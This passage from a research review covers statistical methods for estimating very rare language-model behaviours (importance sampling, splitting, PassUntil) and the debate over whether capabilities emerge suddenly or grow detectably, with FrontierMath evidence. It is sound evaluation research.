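Extrapolation did worse than importance sampling because it recombines the two parts as if they were independent, while Wu and Hilton only made them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, rain and wind could be uncorrelated over a year and still reach their extremes on the same few days. Pairing Monday's rain with Thursday's wind would then give the wrong rate of severe storms. With many more samples, the method improved but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling. More data would have removed chance error, so the remaining error came from the assumption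 of independence.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Suppose someone wants to know how often a random prompt makes a model write more than 20,000 tokens. They send 1,000 random prompts and find that the longest tenth of the answers exceed, say, 800 tokens. They keep those 100 prompts and make small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brings the answer below 800 tokens, until they have 1,000 prompts above that threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the set representative of all random prompts that pass. The longest tenth of the new answers sets a higher threshold, and the process repeats. If 30% of the prompts exceed 20,000 tokens after four such rounds, the estimate is:

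0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003

The estimate is 3 in 100,000, based on 4,600 prompts, with 1,000 at the start and 900 new ones in each of four rounds. Its error is at best about 20%, and larger in practice because the prompts in each round descend from the same 100. Plain sampling would need over 800,000 prompts to get within 20%.

The statistical method of multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, depends on a score that rises as prompts get closer to triggering the event. If prompts that nearly trigger a behaviour score no higher than other prompts, the ones kept in each round are no closer to triggering it than the ones they replaced.

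Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the models' activations instead of the input text, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their score was the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative until the target ranks first. They moved 2,000 sets of activations towards the event in rounds, keeping roughly the top-scoring 40% each time, so estimating a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

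They also replaced the scoring rule, because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't have. For a true rate p and an estimate e, Parulekar and Liu's loss is:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when e is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalises errors by the same factor about equally in either direction. At α = 2, it penalises underestimates more, and with ε = 0 the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest best estimate. The results are weighted so that the same relative error receives about the same penalty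 whether the rate is high or low.

| Method | Loss at α = 1.5 (1 / 2 / 4 layers) | Loss at α = 2 (1 / 2 / 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,550 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,020 / 857 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

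Parulekar and Liu found that extrapolation did better than importance sampling, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. They had fixed a bug in the published extrapolation code, which improved its results. They also scored the raw estimates, and importance sampling often returned zero because it found no triggering input. Whether extrapolation also does better than splitting depends on which kind of error is penalized more. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, which helps its score when underestimates carry the heavier penalty.

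Some of the differences are also smaller than they look. The true rates come from counting occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. An output with a rate of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in that many runs, so its measured rate has an error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat extrapolation on every model at α = 1.5. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

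Splitting on activations relies on its own shaky assumption about how activations are distributed far from their usual values. Parulekar and Liu assumed a distribution with heavy tails. In a check on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low under this assumption, compared with 11 under a normal distribution. The method may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

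### Splitting without access to the model's internals

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a version of splitting that works on models available only through a paid interface. Splitting requires small changes to a prompt, which are awkward to make in text. RareTrap starts from 200 random numbers and uses a fixed rule, based on the vocabulary of a separate "surrogate" model, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a slightly different prompt. The resulting prompts are not questions that people would ask.

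Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost completely. They tested ten open models on both, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length only. They began with 200 prompts and stopped if at least 20 showed the behaviour. Otherwise they went on to 1,000 prompts and added 900 per round. The table gives some of the length results, all with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

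| Model | Estimated chance of 20,000 tokens or more | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh reasoning setting | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning setting | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

In nearly all the GPT-5.4 answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used all of it, so the user would have seen no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so its figure depends on the filter as well as the model.

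Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four cases and compared the average with plain sampling. All four averages fell inside plain sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks cover, and they warn that ties, such as many answers of identical length, can bias the result. Single runs can also be quite inaccurate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, one run gave an estimate of 0.9% for the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens, while another gave 1.5% for reaching 100,000. Every answer that reaches 100,000 tokens has also passed 20,000, so unless the two runs used different prompts, the discrepancy must come from estimation error.

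### What the measured rates mean

Each of these rates, like the slope of a Gumbel-tail forecast, depends on both the model and the chosen prompts. When Eshra and colleagues built prompts for Nemotron-Nano-9B from its own vocabulary, 54.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.9% when they used Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary. Their figures are suited to comparing models on identical prompts, but they say the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. Wu and Hilton's rates apply to random strings of tokens, and each of Angell and colleagues' rates applies to one wording of one request.

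The methods also differ in what a tester must have.

| Method | Numerical measure of severity | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | No, a yes-or-no judge is enough | Yes, to make the altered copy |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Yes, the target token's score | Yes |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Only the model's own token scores | Yes |
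| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Yes, the target token's lead | Yes |
| Splitting on prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Yes, such as answer length | No |

An outside tester of a commercial model can usually use only the last of these, and many dangerous behaviours have no severity measure as simple as length. None of the studies measured a rare success at a hard task. Using splitting to measure how often a model breaks into a server, for instance, would require a score for partial progress, such as the number of steps completed. Importance sampling would require an altered model that breaks in more often than the original.

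Further training can raise or lower a behaviour's rate, so even an exact measurement would not be enough to predict that the behaviour will become more common. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated rate. To detect growth, a developer would have to repeat the measurement on the same prompts as the model trains, or on each new model. If the rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and they made 1,000 attempts before the rise and 1,000 after, they would see no instances in either test about 90% of the time. A method that can measure such low rates could in principle detect the rise, but none of these studies tracked a behaviour through a model's training.

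## Do capabilities appear suddenly, or grow below what tests can see?

Measuring very low success rates can give early warning of a capability that grows gradually, because such a capability will succeed occasionally long before it works most of the time. A capability that forms all at once may produce no early successes to measure. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which pattern is normal, and experiments since then have found both.

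### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to random guessing across several model sizes and then rose well above it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA didn't improve until 68 billion.

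Researchers can misjudge why a model fails at a task. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also saw a weakness in this kind of evidence, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. On six of the tasks, the models' prediction error was already falling at sizes where their scores were still flat. But the falling error didn't explain why the scores eventually jumped, or show at what size they would.

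### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the reported jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row and each is independent of the others, then:

accuracy ≈ p^L

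The same formula applies to a task with ten steps that all have to succeed.

| Success rate per step | Completes all ten steps | Average attempts per completion | Chance that 200 attempts include a completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 169,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 2.9 | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.7 | almost 100% |

A tester who gave each of these models ten attempts would probably see the first three fail every time and the fourth succeed three or four times, which looks like a sudden jump. Scoring the steps separately would show a steady rise. Running many more attempts would also show one, at least from the second model onwards.

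Schaeffer and colleagues tested both remedies on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more problems, even the smallest models beat chance. The second result more directly supports watching for rare successes, because the ability was already there at a rate the original tests were too small to detect. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

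*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that this reply claims too much. If a model answers 2724 when the sum is 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The survey also points out that a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% is a big jump even if it looks smooth on a logarithmic plot. Both objections are fair, but the early sign is still there. In an older result the survey recounts, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The 1% was detectable, although it hardly showed how steep the rise would be.

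The strict score, which counts only complete successes, is often the right measure of present danger, because an intruder who fails at the ninth of ten steps doesn't get in. Scoring each step separately is better for forecasting.

Scoring each step separately can also distinguish between models with nearly the same overall success rate. Suppose a task has ten steps, and one model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time but at the tenth only 0.1% of the time. It completes the task in 0.09% of attempts, about as often as a model that succeeds at every step half the time. If the first model masters its one weak step, its completion rate rises to about 90%, while the second would have to improve at every step to reach that rate.

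How a tester collects answers also affects whether a growing capability is visible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the example of a model whose probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. Its accuracy stays at zero because accuracy here counts only the model's top choice, and one wrong answer is always slightly more likely. A tester who sampled answers from the model's probabilities would have seen the correct one about once in 100 tries at the start and nearly half the time by the end.

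*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) also finds smooth growth in tests that use the model's top choice. The chance that the correct token ranks first, or among the first few, follows a power law as models grow. Raising that chance to the power of the number of tokens produces the familiar S-shaped jump.

### Forecasting from models that already exist

If success grows smoothly, drawing enough samples can reveal it early, which is the idea behind a method called PassUntil. Another approach is to compare many models of different strengths, because a single family usually comes in only three to five sizes, and a steep but smooth rise can fall entirely between two of them.

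Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps with about 100 publicly available models. They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, S, that capture most of the differences between models. Three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation among 77 models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within a family f, these numbers rise in line with the logarithm of the training compute C:

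S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, which is why θ and ν carry the label f. The last step links S to the error rate E on some harder task, with the same coefficients for every family:

log(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α

Success rates may follow an S-shaped curve in which each equal step in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is ten, the rates might run 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. On a 50-question test, a model at either of the first two rates would usually score zero.

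Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and accurately predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks others had called emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

Later work mostly supports the approach but shows its limits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes these laws as more accurate than ones based on compute or parameter count. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applied the idea to current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, that refine their solutions to physical tasks over repeated rounds. Ranking the models by the average of four capability profiles gave the same order as ranking them by their best scores by round 17, but getting the order right is easier than predicting when a particular skill will appear.

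*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a different approach by Snell and colleagues. They gave small models extra training on the task of interest, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used the relationship between this shift and the amount of extra data to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

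Performance on many tasks is still hard to forecast. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction an open challenge. Some failures may come from poorly tuned small models. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law for prediction error when they tried only four combinations of training settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. But tuning is unlikely to explain every failure, because some jumps remain when researchers use smoother measures.

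### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Berti and colleagues list four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores jumped even with partial credit. They also describe experiments in which Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice in models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and still found jumps on two large exams. The models stayed near chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved quickly.

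In another experiment from the survey, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mix, a model memorised essentially none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. The transition was visible in prediction error, so strict scoring could not have created it.

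Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found that scores rose gradually on all twelve benchmarks they checked. This is good evidence about the population of models but weaker evidence about any one of them, because the average across models would rise gradually even if each model improved abruptly at a different size.

Averaging can hide jumps within a single training run too. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) broke down a model's overall error by grouping examples that improved at the same time, and found many abrupt changes that were not visible in the total. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reported a run in which overall error declined smoothly while tests on phrases showed clear transitions. A smooth decline in overall error is therefore little evidence of how any particular skill developed.

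### When the outcome depends on the training run

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suspected that many apparent jumps in capability come from training only one model at each size. They trained 200 small models per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

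At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone with only one model per size could therefore see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of the worst error in each answer.

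There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with one layer never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate training runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mix. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size reached that level when questions made up only 10%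 of the mix.

Because guessing would score 25%, the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer with a valid option. This skill is much simpler than knowing the answer, so the experiment shows less about how knowledge or reasoning emerges.

The results also complicate forecasts based on general prediction error. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same general error have the same capabilities when trained on the same data. But across the 80 seeds in Zhao and colleagues' runs, general error formed a single smooth cluster, while error on the multiple-choice questions formed separate clusters.

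When success depends on the random seed, the outlier is a whole training run, and drawing more samples from one model may reveal little. Suppose 10% of runs with a given recipe produce some dangerous skill. A developer who trains one model has a 90% chance of getting one without the skill, and could test it thoroughly without learning that the recipe sometimes produces it. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the skill at least once. Developers can't do this with their largest models, but they could train many small ones and track the share that acquire the skill. They should be wary of assuming that a retrained model is as safe as the last one just because the recipe hasn't changed.

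It's unclear how common such splits are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities mostly emerged at similar stages across seeds, but a few runs differed greatly.

### When a mechanism forms at once

A sudden change can also occur within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Pythia, a set of open models with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each.

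One task gave the model a sequence, then the same sequence again without its last item, which the model had to supply. All models with 160 million or more parameters eventually learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. In the runs examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, strict scoring can't have caused the jump.

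The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens the model draws on when predicting the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the preceding token and others to the item the model needed to copy.

To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint:

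1. They ran the later checkpoint on a prompt and recorded where each head directed its attention.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced all of their patterns together.

The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could, although nothing else in it had changed. The rest of the network could already use the right information once the attention heads attended to it. The same procedure worked on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

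A tester who looked only at outputs might have had no warning. If the correct token has a probability of one in a million at one checkpoint and one in two at the next, 1,000 samples will probably contain no successes at the first checkpoint and about 500 at the second. But the experiment doesn't rule out an earlier sign. Most of the checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. A probability can also grow from one in a million to one in 1,000 and still be very small, and the methods for measuring rare outputs could in principle detect that growth.

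Baherwani and colleagues also found conditions that make learning more abrupt. They trained small networks on artificial puzzles in which each output depended on a few items in the input. On one puzzle, longer inputs led to longer periods without progress followed by sharper improvements, and with the longest inputs the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the relevant items, rapid learning began within about 100 steps regardless of input length. Skills that depend on finding a few important details in a long document or program may therefore be more likely to appear suddenly, but nobody has shown this for large models.

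### Warning signs inside the network

A mechanism may grow gradually inside a network before it affects the outputs. Researchers call a number that tracks this growth a progress measure. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a one-layer network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

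The model trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network and worked out how it did the sum. It turned the numbers a and b into angles, added the angles, and chose the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) was largest, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. The cosine is largest when c is the correct remainder. The network combined the cosines for five values of w.

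They then went back through training and measured the network's error in two ways, once with only those five frequencies kept and once with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped, which happened as training cleared away the memorised answers. The mechanism had therefore been developing for thousands of passes while accuracy on unseen pairs showed little sign of it.

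These measures were possible only because the researchers already knew what the finished mechanism looked like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective, and that such signals need testing on real predictions before anyone relies on them.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast the emergence of a skill called induction. A model with this skill predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds and raised an alarm when this head's score passed a fixed threshold.

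| Early sign | Correlation with when induction appeared | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Overall prediction error | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Slight early improvement in copying | −0.03 | No useful timing information |

The third row matters most for anyone monitoring outputs. The models got slightly better at copying before the jump, but this improvement did not indicate when the jump would come. The internal sign indicated the timing about 15% of the training run in advance. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The predicted interval contained the actual time of the jump in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

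The alarm also gave false positives. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten. An early improvement in copying was a weak behavioural sign and useless for timing on its own, but requiring it alongside the internal sign eliminated the false alarms. On the models that did learn induction, the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

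This approach needs a named capability and a known precursor. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for a skill such as planning a cyberattack, and models may develop that skill in many ways. Howe also tested a probe that didn't require knowing the capability or its precursor, on networks that showed grokking. At first it seemed to give very early warnings, but it failed a confirmation test on new runs.

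Most of the controlled evidence on sudden emergence comes from small models and simple tasks. Nanda and colleagues used a single-layer model, and the largest model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. A complex skill may draw on dozens of mechanisms that form at different times, in which case success could rise gradually even if each mechanism forms suddenly. Success could also depend on one missing mechanism, in which case the model would go from repeated failure to reliable success once that mechanism formed.

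## Do a weaker model's rare successes foretell a stronger model's reliable ones?

Researchers have studied whether early successes predict later reliability, using small models trained for the purpose and results on a very hard mathematics benchmark. There is less evidence on a dangerous skill, breaking into computer networks.

### Forecasting from one success in 100,000

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a way to measure success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. The tester samples answers to one question, checks each as it arrives, and stops at the r-th correct one. If that took K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after about 100,000 samples. Easy questions need only a few samples, so most of the computing goes into the hard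 ones.

If a tester samples until the r-th success, which comes on attempt K, the success rate that makes this result most probable is r/K. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success changes it far more than an unlucky delay. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000 when r is 1 and about 2 in 1,000 when r is 2. Hu and colleagues used the same method to measure the smaller models and the model they were forecasting, so some of this bias cancels out in their comparison. A tester who needs the true rate could use (r − 1)/(K − 1), which is unbiased when r is at least 2.

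The forecast builds on a well-established pattern in training. As a model's number of parameters N grows, its error in predicting the next token falls towards a floor, following a power law. This error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. Hu and colleagues assume that the floor is zero for every token in the answer, that all the tokens improve at the same rate α, and that one wording accounts for most of the chance of a correct answer. Multiplying the token probabilities together then gives:

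success rate ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

Here c is larger for harder questions. Each tenfold increase in model size N shrinks −log(success rate) by the same factor, so a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line. The Gumbel-tail method uses the same formula for the riskiest query, with the number of queries in place of N.

The table shows what the law predicts for an invented task with α = 0.3.

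| Model size | −log(success rate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 times larger | 5.77 | 1 in 320 |
| 100 times larger | 2.89 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 times larger | 1.45 | 23% |
| 10,000 times larger | 0.73 | 48% |

Under this law, the first tenfold increase in model size multiplies the success rate by about 300, while the last only doubles it, so a skill quickly becomes noticeable and then improves more slowly towards reliability.

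To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted curves to the results of the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the success rate of the largest. One forecast used a single curve for each task's average. The other used a curve for each question, and relied on the models' prediction error on known correct answers to fill in results for questions that the small models hardly ever solved.

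| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve per task | Forecast from one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Programming problems, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value. Some of that precision must be luck, since the same method was off by 2.9% on the same programming problems with the other series, and by 19% on the film task. Still, 19% is a small error for a success rate near 1 in 400.

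A bigger limitation is that the forecasts did not extrapolate far. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. The experiment shows that rare successes can predict slightly more frequent ones in a slightly larger model. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know when success will become routine, which requires forecasting much larger improvements.

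### When the curve bends

Hu and colleagues also tested the models on eight tasks in which a model sees four examples of a deliberately unusual pattern and has to apply it to a new case. On five of the tasks, success rates accelerated with size more than the law predicts, so a straight line through the early points would have underestimated the larger models' success rates. On the other three tasks, at least one of the two smallest models produced no correct answers even with up to 100,000 samples per question.

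The need to complete many steps in a row does not explain this acceleration, although it made success look sudden in the ten-step example. Hu and colleagues proved that if success on each step follows their law, success on the complete task improves more slowly than the law predicts as model size increases, because the hardest step eventually limits it.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task. One works occasionally in small models and improves slowly, while another is almost useless at first but improves quickly and eventually takes over. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, though it had four adjustable numbers instead of two, and they call their check of the idea superficial. If they are right, a weak model's successes may come from a mechanism that the stronger model hardly uses. The weak model's success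 rate would then be a poor guide to the stronger model's.

They fitted these accelerating curves after measuring all the models and did not try to predict them. PassUntil also works only where guessing almost never succeeds. For the film task, they removed titles made of common words, such as "it", because a model could produce them by chance.

### What the best models had solved at least once

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are unlikely. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, counted how many of the 290 private problems in the three lower difficulty tiers any model had ever solved (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025). It reasoned that if a model can solve a problem at all,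 later models are more likely to solve it reliably.

The best single run solved 29% of the problems. Repeated runs solved more, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

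Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems are nearly solvable, but GPT-5 could still have a low success rate on some of them. As Epoch AI points out, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. GPT-5 had made 132 attempts in total at each of the ten problems, and a model with that success rate would have an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts at a given problem.

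Adding runs by other models brought the total solved to 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most models could solve much the same problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it alone could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add 7 percentage points, and further runs of the remaining models another 6, so it guessed that the models of the day would together solve at most 70%.

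It also proposed checking where later models' gains came from. Gains from the 57% would mainly reflect greater reliability, while gains from the other 43% would mean the models were solving problems that earlier ones could not.

### Where the later gains came from

Later scores fit either explanation. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Both are below 57%, so the gains could have come entirely from problems that some model had already solved, but the totals don't show which problems each model solved.

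Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives FrontierMath scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between those dates, so the second score isn't clear evidence that models had gone far beyond anything their predecessors could solve even occasionally. A review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The version released in June corrected 123 problems in the lower three tiers and removed five (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

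The 2025 ceiling may have come mostly from these errors rather than from the models' limits. Epoch AI had allowed for faults in 10% of the problems. If a third of the problems had wrong answers or were unanswerable, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. About 193 of the 290 problems would then have been sound, and models would have solved up to 85% of those at least once by October 2025.

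The revised lower tiers contain about 285 private problems, so a score of 94% means that about 268 were solved. At most 165 of those had a recorded success in October 2025, so at least 103 did not. But Epoch AI corrected more than 103 problems, and earlier models may have failed many of them only because the expected answer was wrong. The new solutions could therefore be mostly a real advance or mostly an effect of the corrections.

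Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems, provides a cleaner comparison because, before revising the set, Epoch AI reported how many of the problems each model solved had not been solved before. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* with the GPT-5.4 results. The split for GPT-5.4 Pro follows from its total and the number of problems solved before its run.

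| New runs | Problems solved before, and how many the new runs solved | Problems never solved before, and how many the new runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy together | 8 of 8 | 1 of 40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 of 13 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 17 of 18 | 1 of 30 |

Each new model was far more likely to solve a problem if some earlier model had already solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro had an 85% chance of solving a previously solved problem and an 11% chance of solving any other. This is the best direct evidence that an isolated success can predict later ones, although this is probably partly because earlier successes identify the easier problems. A good human ranking of the problems by difficulty might also predict some of the later successes.

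The comparison also makes the prediction look easier than it was, because the earlier successes were sometimes very recent. At least one of the 13 came from another version of GPT-5.2. In October 2025, models had solved only nine Tier 4 problems, so at least six of the 15 that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved had no recorded solution at that point. A forecast based on the October list would have missed at least 40% of GPT-5.2 Pro's successes.

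After the revision, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, or about 36 of 41 private problems. Models had solved 20 problems by the time of GPT-5.4's test, and Epoch AI later corrected 12. Even if Fable 5 solved every problem in both groups, it also solved at least four unchanged problems that no model had solved by then. So corrections and greater reliability on previously solved problems can't account for the whole gain.

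Repeated runs of a weaker setting can also approximate one run of a stronger setting. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in one run. The two sets of solved problems overlapped, but each included a different problem that no model had solved before.

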